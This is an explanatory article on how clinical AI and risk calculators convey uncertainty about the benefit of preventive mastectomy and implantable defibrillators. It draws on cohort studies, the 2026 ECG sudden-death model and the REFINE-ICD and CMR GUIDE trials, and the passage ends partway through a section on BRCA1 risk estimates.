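# How clinical AI can convey uncertainty about the benefit of irreversible preventive treatment

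## Preventive surgery, implanted devices and the software that advises on them

An irreversible preventive intervention is a treatment that a person receives before the disease or event it should prevent, and that doctors can undo only with difficulty or not at all. For example, surgeons remove healthy breasts and ovaries from women with a high inherited risk of cancer, and cardiologists implant defibrillators in people who may develop a fatal heart rhythm. Choosing whom to treat requires predicting who is at risk, and software now does a growing part of that work. Such software is a form of clinical decision support, which gives clinicians or patients information or recommendations about a particular patient's care. A patient who learns that an estimate overstated the benefit can stop taking a tablet but cannot undo the removal of her breasts, so before surgery she has more reason to ask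 how certain the benefit is.

### The treatments

BRCA1 and BRCA2 are genes that help cells repair DNA, and some inherited variants greatly raise the risk of cancer. *Surgical Outcomes After Risk-Reducing Mastectomy Among BRCA1 and BRCA2 Carriers* (Wiberg, Hägglund and colleagues, 2026) gives the average lifetime risk for women with a harmful BRCA1 variant as 72% for breast cancer and 44% for ovarian cancer. For women with a harmful BRCA2 variant, it is 69% for breast cancer and 17% for ovarian cancer.

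Risk-reducing mastectomy, the removal of both healthy breasts, lowers the incidence of breast cancer in these women by 90% or more. It has been harder to establish whether it also lengthens life, although *Survival After Risk-Reducing Mastectomy in Patients With Pathogenic Variants*, which pools five observational studies, reports lower mortality than with screening. Willert, Mellemkjær and colleagues (2025), in *Time trends, uptake, and oncological effects of risk-reducing surgeries*, found that only 21% of Danish carriers had the operation within ten years of their test result. In the Swedish cohort that Wiberg and colleagues followed, 19 of 507 women (3.7%) had a major surgical complication within 30 days. The operation can also cause chronic, sometimes permanent, chest pain, and many women lose sensation in the breast. Regret still seems to be rare. Song, Teo and colleagues (2018), in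 *Surgery for BRCA, TP53 and PALB2*, cite a review in which 95% of women reported none.

The choice to remove the ovaries and fallopian tubes is different because no screening method reliably catches ovarian cancer early. European guidelines recommend the operation at 35 to 40 for BRCA1 carriers and at 40 to 45 for BRCA2 carriers. The operation causes immediate menopause, and Song and colleagues list coronary heart disease, osteoporosis and poorer sexual functioning among the consequences.

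A woman with cancer in one breast may ask her surgeon to remove the healthy one too. *CBCRisk-Mastectomy* (Sajal, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that among US women aged 20 to 44 who had surgery for early-stage cancer in one breast, the share choosing this rose from 10.5% in 2004 to 33.3% in 2012. Yet the typical patient in the paper's data has a 1.06% chance of cancer in the second breast over five years. BRCA carriers face a much higher risk, around 30–40% over 20 years for those with a BRCA1 variant, according to *Hereditary Breast Cancer*. For women without such a variant, it is not clear that the operation prolongs life. Some still want it to relieve worry or to have a symmetrical chest, benefits that cancer statistics don't measure.

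The implantable defibrillator sits under the skin or muscle of the chest, usually with wires, called leads, running through a vein into the heart. When it detects a dangerous fast rhythm, it uses pacing or a shock to stop it. Doctors can remove the device, so it is not strictly irreversible, but removal has its own risks. In *Impact of hospital lead extraction volume*, 2.45% of patients had a complication from lead extraction, and 0.45% both had a major complication and died. Those patients had infected devices, and a healthier person who changed her mind might fare better. Keeping the device also has risks. *Long-Term Complications Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (Simpson, Yoder and colleagues, 2025) describes broken leads, blocked veins, leaking heart valves and unnecessary shocks.

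Papa, Chianese and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary trends and outcomes in European ICD recipients*, examined the records of 2,184 people in Rotterdam and Basel who had received an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD). Within five years the device had correctly treated a dangerous rhythm in 26.4% of them, and in only 20.2% of those who received it between 2014 and 2017. The figure is probably lower still for primary-prevention patients, who receive the device before any such rhythm has occurred, because nearly four in ten of the whole group were not in that category. Not every treated episode is a life saved, since some fast rhythms stop by themselves.

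All these treatments are sure to cause some harm, starting on the day of the operation. Only some patients benefit, and none can tell whether they are among them. A woman who is free of breast cancer at 70, thirty years after a mastectomy, cannot find out whether she would have been free of it without the operation. Patients also always have an alternative. *Evaluating high-risk breast cancer surveillance outcomes in BRCA mutation carriers* lists preventive drugs and closer surveillance as alternatives for carriers, and heart patients have drugs that lower the risk of sudden death. "Benefit" therefore has to mean benefit over one of those alternatives.

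### Risk and benefit in a group of 100

Suppose 100 people have the same age, test results and medical history. Without an operation, 20 of them will have the event it is meant to prevent within ten years, so their baseline risk is 20%. With the operation, 10 will have it. The treatment effect is the difference the operation makes to the outcome compared with a stated alternative (here, no operation), and it can be expressed in several ways.

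The relative risk reduction is the share of events that the operation prevents, here 10 out of 20, or 50%. The absolute risk reduction is the baseline risk minus the risk with the operation, here 20% minus 10%, or 10 percentage points (10 people per 100). The number needed to treat is 100 divided by the absolute risk reduction in percentage points, so here surgeons operate on 10 people to prevent one event.

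The two reductions are linked by a simple product:

absolute risk reduction = baseline risk × relative risk reduction

Halving a risk can bring a large benefit or almost none, depending on the starting risk. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 2*, point out that it may take a person from 2% to 1% or from 40% to 20%. The number needed to treat to prevent one event is 100 in the first case and 5 in the second. This number also rises when the alternative treatment improves. *Time to rethink ICD indications in non-ishaemic cardiomyopathy?* gives numbers needed to treat of 17 and 23 for defibrillators in two trials, and a modelled 43 for patients who take the full set of modern heart drugs. Doctors like this measure more than patients do. Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, report that patients understand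 it poorly and that it may make a treatment look better than it is.

A baseline risk also means very little unless it comes with a group and a period. The 72% for BRCA1 carriers is a lifetime risk. In the Swedish cohort, carriers who kept their breasts developed cancer at a rate of 162 per 10,000 women per year, or about 15 in 100 over ten years. Both figures are fair descriptions of the risk, but a woman of 38 who hears only one may well decide differently depending on which it is.

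### What a patient may not know

Suppose all 100 people in the example have the operation, and that it causes none of the feared events itself. Ten people have the event anyway, and ten avoid it because of the operation. The other 80 would never have had the event, but they have the same surgical scars as everyone else. At the end, 90 people are well, and there is no way to tell which ten of them the operation helped. This is chance uncertainty, which statisticians call aleatory uncertainty. It means not knowing which people will have the event, even when the risk is known exactly.

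When a program prints "your benefit is 10%", it is giving an individualised benefit estimate, which is the average treatment effect expected among people who share the patient's recorded characteristics. It has not measured anything inside her. Recording another characteristic can split the group. For example, a new blood test might reveal that 50 of the 100 people had a risk of 38% and the other 50 a risk of 2%. The average is still 20%, but half the group now has very little reason to accept surgery. Some of what looks like pure chance is due to information the software doesn't have.

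Knowledge uncertainty (epistemic uncertainty, or ambiguity) is uncertainty about the numbers themselves. The study behind the 20% may have been small, with data that fit anything from 10% to 30%. The operation might prevent half of the events, or as few as 30% or as many as 70%. These ranges are called uncertainty intervals, and they contain the values compatible with the data and the model's assumptions. The operation would spare 3 people in 100 if both values were at the low end, and 21 if both were at the high end. A proper calculation would give a somewhat narrower range, since both inputs are unlikely to be at their extremes together. More and better studies would reduce this uncertainty, but they would not tell the patient whether she is one of the ten people in 100 the operation is estimated to spare.

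An interval can also be narrow and wrong. Suppose the 50% came from comparing people who chose the operation with people who declined it, and the first group was already younger and healthier. A million such records would give a very precise estimate of a difference that the operation only partly caused. Real studies have this problem. Among the Swedish women, the median age at genetic testing was 37 for those who had a mastectomy and 51 for those who did not, and those who had the operation also had fewer other illnesses. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes direct uncertainty, which is about the number, from indirect uncertainty, which is about the quality of the underlying knowledge.

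Medicine calls a graded judgement of that quality "certainty of evidence". GRADE, a widely used rating system that Guyatt and colleagues set out, has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating if the studies are biased, imprecise or inconsistent with one another, if they address a somewhat different question, or if unfavourable results have probably gone unpublished.

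The evidence rating depends partly on how large a benefit would matter to patients. One pooled analysis of steroids for pneumonia found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 6 to 52. If the smallest worthwhile benefit is 5 fewer deaths per 1,000, the whole interval is above it. If it is 10, part of the interval is below it, and reviewers mark the evidence down. The smallest worthwhile benefit is presumably much larger for removing a healthy organ than for a course of steroids, and patients will disagree about what it is.

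### The kinds of software

The oldest tools are risk calculators, which turn a short list of facts into a percentage. Sajal and colleagues built one for women who have had cancer in one breast and are deciding whether to have the other removed. It uses nine items, including age at diagnosis, breast density, family history and the type of the first cancer, to estimate the chance of a new cancer over five years. It separates patients only modestly. Given one woman who went on to have a second cancer and one who did not, it assigns the higher risk to the woman who had the second cancer about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The developers could not measure its calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed frequencies (about 20% of women given a 20% risk should get cancer), because they had selected three unaffected women for every affected one, which fixed the frequency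 in advance. The calculator estimates only baseline risk, so the surgeon has to supply the estimate of how the operation would change it.

Other models analyze a mammogram or an electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, for patterns associated with later disease. Their output is also usually a risk. They can use details that no clinician would think to write down, but their results seldom come with reasons that a patient could check.

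Models that estimate benefit provide information closer to what the patient wants to know. In principle, they predict her outcome with and without the treatment and take the difference. Gray, Page and colleagues (2024) found examples for weighing the risks and benefits of an encephalitis vaccine and for predicting improvement after a hip operation, in *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*.

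Patients may also consult chatbots, which use large language models to answer in ordinary prose. Unlike a calculator, whose developers fix the form of its output, a chatbot may give a percentage, a paragraph of caveats or a flat recommendation, depending on how the patient phrases the question. She may be asking about a number she has already seen. *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* notes that American rules on access to medical records have made patients more likely to come across AI risk scores themselves.

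### How much uncertainty the tools in use display

Gray and colleagues searched three databases for papers published up to March 2024 and included 130, each on a tool that clinicians used, researchers had validated in practice, or anyone could access. They counted every algorithm that learns from data as AI. The most common was logistic regression, a statistical method that long predates the current wave of AI. Most of the tools were for clinicians, and 23 were for patients or for both.

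Of the 130 tools, 90 expressed some uncertainty in their output. Of these, 68 gave only a probability, such as "risk of X = 70%". A handful used frequencies instead ("10 out of 100"), and a few drew an icon array, a grid of figures coloured to show how many people are affected. The review cites only six tools that put a confidence interval around a probability or score.

Whether a bare probability counts as conveying uncertainty is open to dispute. Van der Bles and colleagues use the output of QRISK, a British calculator for heart attack and stroke, as an example of a statement with no mention of uncertainty, because it gives only the patient's ten-year risk, 12.3%. The two classifications differ because a percentage conveys uncertainty due to chance but not how well anyone knows the percentage. The stricter reading is the useful one for someone weighing surgery. Under it, at most 22 of the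 130 tools still count, about one in six, and some of those only restated the probability as a frequency.

Even the probability could be hard to interpret. One tool for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing stops during sleep, returned "30.9% – low risk" for a test patient. Gray and colleagues point out that this might mean that 31% of similar people have the condition, that the patient has it on 31% of nights, or that she has it for 31% of the time she is asleep. They add that a range of 29–33% would suggest a stable result, whereas a range of 5–95% would be grounds for ignoring the tool. Users cannot distinguish these two cases if the screen shows only the central estimate.

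Fifty-one tools sorted patients into risk levels, such as "low risk". Only 35 of the papers on tools that classify patients explained the rule for assigning them, and 17 of those 35 used an arbitrary cut-off. A doctor may easily take "high risk" as an instruction to treat, although nobody has weighed the harms of treatment in setting the cut-off.

These counts describe calculators better than they describe the newer software, because the search of the main medical database excluded papers with "image" or "imaging" in the title or abstract and ended before most of today's chatbots existed. It also covered 44 medical specialties, of which preventive surgery was a small part. Only one of the 130 papers tested how a tool's stated uncertainty affected decisions. Its model could return "unsure", and the researchers checked whether that reduced the number of cases the model missed.

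## Why a high predicted risk does not show that treatment will help

Patients need to know how much a treatment would reduce their risk, but a tool that predicts only the risk leaves this out. To estimate the expected benefit, the predicted risk must be multiplied by a relative risk reduction that holds for the kind of person the tool identifies. Researchers have tested whether the relative risk reduction from implantable defibrillators holds for people with markers of high risk, by giving the device to about half of them and comparing outcomes.

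Doctors implant defibrillators to prevent sudden cardiac death, in which the heart abruptly stops pumping, usually because of a dangerously fast rhythm. They choose candidates mainly by the left ventricular ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. Guidelines recommend a device for certain patients with heart failure whose fraction is 35% or lower. But most sudden cardiac deaths occur in people with milder impairment, who do not qualify, as Joseph Selvanayagam, a cardiologist at Flinders University, points out in a European Society of Cardiology announcement (2026). Many patients who do qualify never need the device.

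Ziad Obermeyer of the University of California, Berkeley, who has built a better marker of risk, said in a statement carried by HCPLive (2026) that "we have the cure for this problem" and that doctors cannot tell in time who needs it. That is right only if the device works in the people found to be at high risk.

### The electrocardiogram model of 2026

In June 2026 Obermeyer and his colleagues published a deep-learning model in *Nature* that uses a ten-second electrocardiogram to predict sudden cardiac death within a year. They had more than 440,000 recordings from roughly 180,000 people in Sweden, matched to death certificates, according to Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*. The main results come from 119,541 recordings, made in 35,885 people under 80, that the team had set aside during training. Given one recording that was followed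 by a sudden death and one that was not, the model assigns the higher risk to the first about 87% of the time. The breast cancer calculator scores 62% on the same kind of measure.

Patient Care Online's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (2026) reports that the model flags 2.2% of the sample, and that 7.0% of those flagged die suddenly each year, compared with 4.6% of people with a low ejection fraction. That is a very high risk for a group found with such a cheap test, but 93 of every 100 people flagged do not die suddenly within the year.

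Only 13.9% of the flagged group had a known low ejection fraction. Many of the other 86% had never had the ultrasound test that measures it, so we can't conclude that the test missed them all. About half of the flagged recordings came from people with no ejection fraction on file, calculated from a breakdown in the paper's *Peer Review File*, which covers an earlier version with slightly different numbers. The model does add information for people who have had the test, since those it flagged despite a normal result had a yearly sudden death rate of 6.4%.

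The team also tested the model on data from a large American health system, where it separated patients well (82%), and from a Taiwanese hospital registry, where it did less well (77%). Neither dataset measured quite the same thing as the Swedish one. The American data record dangerous heart rhythms rather than sudden deaths, and the Taiwanese registry compares selected cases with selected controls. One referee called parts of this validation "forced". Obermeyer and colleagues replied that no single definition of sudden cardiac death is perfect, so success across several is reassuring.

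The Swedish cut-off, a predicted risk of 4.0%, flagged 1.8% of recordings in Sweden but 22.6% when applied to the American data. The paper attributes the difference to the American patients being sicker and more varied, and their high-risk group did have many dangerous rhythms (10.9% a year). Still, a hospital that used the model with its original cut-off might tell more than one in five patients that they were at high risk of sudden death.

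Calibration in Sweden was good overall, but people who had an ejection fraction on record died suddenly more often than the model predicted. The model was also worse at distinguishing which of these people would die suddenly, with a success rate of about 74%, compared with 84% for the whole sample in that version. These people are the most likely to be discussing a device, because cardiologists have already examined them.

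None of this tests whether a defibrillator would help. The closest evidence in the study is that high-risk patients who already had one were 54.4% less likely to die than the team expected. But cardiologists had chosen those patients, rather than assigning the devices at random, and they knew things that the tracing does not contain. A referee of the earlier version noticed that, in a single analysis, defibrillators lowered deaths overall but seemed to raise the risk of sudden death. The authors attributed this to doctors choosing patients who were already more likely to die suddenly.

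The authors had a good reply. When they applied the same method to people with a low ejection fraction, the result was close to what randomised trials had found. But doctors who implant a defibrillator for a low ejection fraction are following a guideline, and no guideline told them to implant one for this pattern on an electrocardiogram, so patients with the pattern who had a defibrillator were probably unusual in other ways. The authors write that randomised trials are needed, and Obermeyer told Scientific American that he would not suggest getting a defibrillator because of the score alone, but would use the score to choose people for further tests.

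### A survival curve for each patient

Developers at Johns Hopkins University published an earlier model, SSCAR (Survival Study of Cardiac Arrhythmia Risk), in 2022. It analyses magnetic resonance images of scar tissue in the heart, along with clinical data, for people whose heart muscle has been damaged by blocked arteries. It gives the patient a curve rather than a single percentage. *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* describes the curve as showing the patient's chance of avoiding death from arrhythmia over ten years, with an estimate of how uncertain the curve is.

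That is more than almost any tool in Gray and colleagues' review displayed. But the claims made for it went further than the results. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Personalizing Risk for Sudden Cardiac Death* (2022), a member of the team says that the algorithm can "determine who is at risk for cardiac death and when it will occur". Its concordance was 0.74 on an independent set of patients, so in about one in four pairs it gave the higher risk to the person who survived longer. Its concordance on the developers' internal data had been 0.83. Such a drop is common when a model learns from few patients, and *Prediction of sudden cardiac death using artificial intelligence* lists 269 for this one.

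Even if the software calculates the uncertainty around the curve well, that uncertainty is only about survival under one course of treatment. To show a benefit, SSCAR would need to draw a second curve for the same patient under the other choice, which it does not do.

### Two trials that selected patients by a marker

In a trial called REFINE-ICD, Derek Exner and his colleagues tested whether two warning signs predicted death after a heart attack and whether treating people who had both signs improved survival. They looked for the signs in long electrocardiogram recordings from nearly 2,000 people who had had a heart attack at least two months earlier. One sign was abnormal heart rate turbulence, a faulty adjustment of the pulse after an extra beat. The other was T-wave alternans, a beat-to-beat variation in the part of the tracing where the heart muscle recovers. Together, the signs clearly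 identified people at higher risk. People with both died at 2.59 times the rate of people without them (95% interval 1.97 to 3.40), as the European Society of Cardiology (2025) reported.

The researchers then randomly assigned 597 people who had both signs and an ejection fraction of 36–50% to a defibrillator plus drugs or to drugs alone. After an average of 5.7 years, 24.5% of the device group and 21.3% of the drugs-only group had died. The hazard ratio was 1.07 (0.77 to 1.50). A hazard ratio compares the rates at which two groups have an event, and equals 1 when there is no difference.

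That interval is compatible with anything from about 25% fewer deaths to about 50% more, so on its own it does not rule out a useful benefit. The rate of sudden death limits how large that benefit could be. Only 3.8% of the people on drugs alone died suddenly, so a device that prevented all of those deaths and did no harm would have lowered total mortality from 21.3% to about 17.5%. Among people given the actual device, 2.6% still died suddenly.

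In CMR GUIDE, presented in August 2026, Selvanayagam and his colleagues used a different marker, scar tissue visible on magnetic resonance images, which is the same kind of evidence that SSCAR analyses. At 18 sites in Australia, Germany and Britain, they randomly assigned 353 people with this scarring and an ejection fraction of 36–50% to a defibrillator or to an implanted recorder that monitors the heart but cannot treat it. The main outcome was sudden cardiac death or a serious arrhythmia, meaning one that made the patient lose consciousness or significantly lowered their blood pressure.

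The results below are from HCPLive's *ICD Fails to Reduce SCD/HSVA in CMR GUIDE Trial* (2026) and American College of Cardiology's *CMR GUIDE*.

| Outcome (median follow-up 6.3 years) | Defibrillator, 180 people | Recorder, 173 people | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden death or serious arrhythmia | 14 (7.8%) | 16 (9.2%) | 0.76 (0.37–1.58) |
| Sudden death alone | 3 (1.7%) | 10 (5.8%) | 0.26 (0.07–0.95) |
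| Serious arrhythmia alone | 12 (6.7%) | 6 (3.5%) | 1.77 (0.65–4.81) |
| Main outcome, under 70 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 0.28 (0.09–0.89) |
| Main outcome, 70 or over | 16.9% | 7.5% | 2.33 (0.75–7.26) |

The main result is neutral, but the result for sudden death is encouraging, and the difference between them can plausibly be explained. When a defibrillator stops a rhythm that would have been fatal, an arrhythmia is recorded instead of a death, and an outcome that counts the two equally does not show the improvement. But the sudden death result is based on 13 deaths, and deaths from all causes were similar in the two groups. The European Society of Cardiology described the reduction in sudden death as significant in its announcement. According to HCPLive, however, the analysis plan did not include formal significance tests of the outcome's separate components, and the trial was too small to detect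 differences in them.

The trial also enrolled fewer people than the 428 planned in *cardiac magnetic resonance guided management of mild moderate left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, Veeva's copy of the registry entry. Those who enrolled had fewer events than the investigators had projected.

### The result in younger patients

Among people under 70 in CMR GUIDE, those who received a defibrillator had 72% fewer main-outcome events than those who received a recorder. This is the trial's most interesting result for a 55-year-old woman with scar tissue in her heart, and software that searches for the evidence closest to her case would probably retrieve it.

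The percentages in the table imply that, among people under 70, there were 4 events in about 121 people with a defibrillator and 12 in about 120 with a recorder. Among older people, there were 10 events in 59 people with a defibrillator and 4 in 53 with a recorder. (The European Society of Cardiology's announcement lists 68% of participants as over 70, which cannot be right because the median age was 65. The counts imply that 68% were under 70.) If three or four people had fared differently, the pattern would look much less striking.

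The investigators examined six characteristics, including age. The usual test for whether the effect of treatment differs between subgroups gave a P value of 0.01 for age. A difference at least this large would occur in about 1 in 100 trials if age made no difference to the effect. If none of the six characteristics made a difference and the tests were independent, about 6 in 100 trials would have at least one P value this low, and about 26 in 100 would have at least one below the conventional 0.05. The investigators did not adjust for testing several characteristics, and they describe the finding as hypothesis-generating.

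The neutral overall result is a separate reason to doubt the large benefit estimated for younger people. If a treatment makes little difference on average but helps younger people a great deal, it must harm older people. The estimate for the over-70s does suggest harm, with more than twice as many events among those with a defibrillator. But it is hard to see why the device would cause more events, and the interval for older people easily includes no effect. Chance probably explains much of the apparent harm, and it may explain much of the apparent benefit too, because one random split of the same 30 events produced both.

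Selvanayagam nevertheless suggests discussing the data with younger patients as part of shared decision-making, which seems reasonable. The investigators had planned the age analysis in advance, and an earlier trial, DANISH, had found a similar pattern. The pattern is also plausible because younger people are less likely to die of something else soon after the device saves them. A patient might well feel cheated if she learned years later that her doctor had known of the result and had not told her.

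But the discussion has to include the rest of the table. A patient who hears "72% fewer events" gets a much stronger message than one who hears that 4 people had an event instead of 12, that the reverse seemed to happen in older people, and that deaths overall did not differ. In the trial's accompanying editorial, Sana Al-Khatib concluded that more randomised trials are urgently needed in people selected by scar.

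### Why people at high risk may not benefit

A patient's high risk of death may come from causes that a defibrillator cannot prevent. In REFINE-ICD, 47.4% of deaths were non-cardiac. Signs such as T-wave alternans may partly reflect general ill health, as older work suggested. *Risk Stratification of Sudden Cardiac Death After Acute Myocardial Infarction* describes the MASTER trial, in which 575 people with a previous heart attack and a very low ejection fraction all had defibrillators. Abnormal T-wave alternans was associated with higher total mortality but not with sudden death or with rhythms that the device correctly treated, so it did not identify the people a defibrillator could save.

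A defibrillator also cannot prevent every sudden death or every death from heart disease, because it corrects certain fast rhythms but does nothing for a heart that is too weak to pump. One referee of the *Nature* paper raised this concern about the people with the highest predicted risk. In the Swedish data, sudden deaths rose steeply in this group but recorded dangerous rhythms rose less steeply, so the model might be identifying more deaths that no device could prevent. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledged this possibility in the paper, but they think it more likely that many of these patients die before anyone can record the rhythm. In a simulation, they reproduced the pattern by assuming only about 10% less testing in the riskiest tenth of patients. The model was also little better than guessing at identifying people who had non-arrhythmic deaths, which supports their explanation, but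 only a trial could show how many of the deaths are preventable.

Heart drugs have also improved since the trials that established defibrillators. When drugs prevent more of the sudden deaths, fewer remain for the device to prevent. *Nothing to REFINE Yet*, Dan's commentary on REFINE-ICD, puts the number needed to treat to save one life at 5 in the 1990s and 38 now. The comparison is rough because Dan does not give the period over which each figure applies, but other evidence also points to a shrinking benefit. *Defibrillatoren nach Herzinfarkt* (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, 2026) reports a study of heart attack patients with a reduced ejection fraction, for whom the case for a defibrillator had seemed settled. The study, led by Alireza Sepehri Shamloo of the German Heart Center in Berlin, found that the survival advantage of preventive defibrillators shrank steadily between 1995 and 2014. The researchers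 think it has probably disappeared.

Software trained on old trials would apply their relative risk reduction to patients who now take better drugs, so it could overstate the benefit of treatment even if its risk predictions were perfectly calibrated.

The device's own harms reduce any remaining benefit. In CMR GUIDE, people with defibrillators had more complications, mostly from the leads, and reported modestly worse quality of life, by 5.8 points on a heart failure questionnaire (2.4 to 9.3). A score that counts only deaths or arrhythmias leaves out these harms.

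Finally, many studies count the times a defibrillator treated a dangerous rhythm rather than the deaths it prevented, because the device records these treatments automatically and they are more common than deaths. CMR GUIDE gives a rough idea of how many of these rhythms would have stopped by themselves. The defibrillator group had 12 people with serious arrhythmias and the recorder group had 6, while the defibrillator group had 7 fewer sudden deaths. If the 6 extra arrhythmias were deaths averted, the other 6 were events that people survive without a defibrillator. The numbers are tiny, but a model that counted each of the 12 as a life saved would have overstated the benefit about twofold.

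How often hospitals record these arrhythmias also depends on where the patient lives. Obermeyer and colleagues note that American hospitals are paid more when they document them, and so have more reason to look for them than Swedish hospitals do. The predictions of a model trained on such records therefore partly reflect hospital billing.

### Scores that claim to predict benefit

Some developers have tried to account for competing causes of death. Suppose two patients each have a 15% chance of a dangerous rhythm over the next few years. One has a 5% chance of dying of something else in that time, and the other has a 30% chance. A defibrillator will probably do more for the first patient, even though a model of arrhythmia alone would rate them the same. The MADIT-ICD benefit score, named after a series of defibrillator trials, estimates both kinds of risk. It rates the expected benefit as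 high when the risk of a dangerous rhythm is much larger than the risk of dying without first having one. The Seattle proportional risk model similarly estimates what share of a patient's risk of death is risk of sudden death.

The MADIT-ICD score compares two risks, which is an improvement on using one alone, but the word "benefit" overstates what the score shows. It does not compare similar people with and without a defibrillator, and it uses arrhythmias in place of deaths, which has the problem just described.

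It has not performed well on new patients either. *A pipeline for developing deep learning prognostic prediction models* lists MADIT-ICD and the Seattle model among several scores, none of which has performed well enough on outside data for clinical use. Newer models may do better at predicting non-arrhythmic death, which is one half of the task. According to a 2025 statement by European and American heart rhythm societies, cited in the review that describes SSCAR, AI can predict such deaths from electrocardiograms and clinical data with a success rate of about 80%.

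The largest effort to predict sudden death after a heart attack more accurately than the ejection fraction does has been PROFID, a European project that pooled individual patients' records from many cohorts. Its models performed poorly. Dan concludes from the results, published in 2024, that the ejection fraction and other clinical predictors cannot accurately predict sudden death for an individual.

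The *Nature* model's 87% does not necessarily contradict this result, because the two studies included different people. Many in the Swedish sample were fairly healthy, and it is much easier to tell a healthy person from a sick one than to rank people who have all had heart attacks. The model's weaker results among Swedes with a measured ejection fraction fit this explanation. The electrocardiogram may also contain information that PROFID's predictors lacked, but nobody has compared the two approaches in the same patients.

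After studying how to predict risk, PROFID's researchers began a trial to measure benefit. The trial, PROFID EHRA, enrolls people who qualify for a defibrillator after a heart attack under current guidelines and randomly assigns them to receive one or to be treated with modern drugs alone. The results are not yet available. Until they are, even the standard rule for implanting defibrillators after a heart attack depends on a treatment effect that researchers measured in an earlier era of treatment.

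### What to display when only the risk is known

When the *Nature* model flags a patient, the software should leave the benefit of a device blank and explain why. A developer could calculate a benefit by multiplying the 7.0% yearly risk by the 54.4% lower mortality among people who already had devices. The result, 3.8 percentage points a year, would seem to strongly favor operating. Using the hazard ratio from REFINE-ICD instead would suggest that the device does slight harm. Neither figure comes from a trial in people like this patient, and an interval around either one would only make it seem more reliable than it is.

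The screen can still show the patient that among 100 Swedish patients with recordings like hers, about 7 died suddenly within a year and 93 did not. A sentence beside this should state that no trial has tested defibrillators in people chosen by this model. Writing "no benefit" would be wrong, because it implies that a trial found none. REFINE-ICD did test defibrillators, so for someone who matches its patients, the screen should give the deaths in both groups and the interval. If the screen shows a younger patient with scar tissue the CMR GUIDE result for her age group, it should also show the overall result and the small numbers on which the age-group result is based.

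The label "high risk" needs particular care because cardiologists have long treated it as close to a recommendation for a defibrillator. Obermeyer and colleagues set their cut-off from sudden death rates in the untreated groups of earlier defibrillator trials. Their flagged patients are therefore as likely to die suddenly as the people in those trials, but a defibrillator may be less likely to save them.

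A further test is often the most useful thing to suggest alongside the risk. About half of the flagged recordings in the earlier version of the study came from people with no ejection fraction on file. An ultrasound scan would show which of them have a fraction of 35% or less. Randomised trials have measured what a defibrillator does for such patients, even if the drugs have improved since. For the others, the benefit would still be unknown, and the cardiologist could tell them so before discussing an operation.

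## How the uncertainty of one person's expected benefit is calculated

Nobody can both have an operation and go without it, so researchers cannot measure its benefit to one person, and software has no examples of that benefit to learn from. An individualised benefit estimate is an average over similar people, and any interval that software shows around "your benefit" applies to that average.

A 38-year-old woman who carries a harmful BRCA1 variant and has never had cancer can have both breasts removed, or keep them and have magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) every year along with mammograms. Doctors have better evidence to guide her decision than they have for the heart patients whom the electrocardiogram model flags, because several studies have followed women like her who chose surgery and others who chose screening. Three of these studies have appeared since September 2025.

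### Two routes to an estimate

Most estimates multiply two numbers that come from different places:

benefit = p0 × (1 − RR)

Here p0 is the baseline risk, and RR is the relative risk, which is the risk with the operation divided by the risk without it. The relative risk reduction is 1 − RR. Estimates of p0 come from a prediction model or a cohort, and estimates of RR come from studies that compare treated with untreated people.

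The formula works only if the operation reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion, whether that risk is high or low. RR must also measure the effect of the operation, not other differences between the women who chose it and those who didn't. Both numbers must refer to the same outcome, period and alternative to surgery. *Survival After Risk-Reducing Mastectomy in Patients With Pathogenic Variants* found that total mortality after mastectomy was 63% lower than with MRI screening, but 84% lower than with mammograms alone. A program that applied the 84% figure to a woman who has an MRI every year would overstate how much surgery would benefit her.

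The other method estimates the effect directly from trial data, without assuming that it is the same for everyone. A causal forest is one way to do this. It takes a random subset of the trial's participants and splits them by some characteristic, such as age, choosing the split that makes the effect of treatment differ most between the two groups. It keeps splitting while each group has enough treated and untreated people to compare. In careful versions, half of the subset determines the splits and the other half is used to estimate the effects. Otherwise, chance outcomes that led to a split would also distort the estimated effects. The program repeats this process with many other random subsets. For a new patient, it finds the participants who were most often placed in the same groups as she is, and compares the outcomes of those who were treated with the outcomes of those who were not.

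A causal forest needs a lot of data. If a trial divides evenly into younger and older people, the difference between the effects in the two halves has twice the standard error of the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes about four times as many participants as detecting that effect. With fewer, the forest will produce patterns like the one for age in CMR GUIDE, and nobody can tell whether they are real. The method also assumes that treatment was assigned at random, or that the recorded characteristics capture every relevant reason why people did or didn't get it.

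No randomised trial of risk-reducing mastectomy exists, and there will probably never be one. A causal forest could use cohort data instead, but a Dutch cohort with 1,712 BRCA1 carriers recorded only one death from breast cancer after surgery, which is too few to estimate how the effect on mortality differs between subgroups. The software therefore has to calculate this woman's expected benefit by multiplying her risk without surgery by the relative risk reduction from surgery.

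### What the cohorts found

*Risks of breast, ovarian, and contralateral breast cancer* puts BRCA1 carriers' risk of breast cancer by age 80 at 72%, with a 95% interval of 65–79%. That figure includes risk from years that a 38-year-old woman has already lived through. A ten-year risk is easier to match with the data on deaths, and it can be calculated from the Swedish cohort. Wiberg and colleagues counted 87 breast cancers in 5,177 woman-years among the cohort's BRCA1 carriers who still had their breasts, a rate of 168 per 10,000 woman-years. At that rate, the ten-year risk is 15.5%, with an interval of about 12.6% to 18.7% to account for chance variation in the number of cancers.

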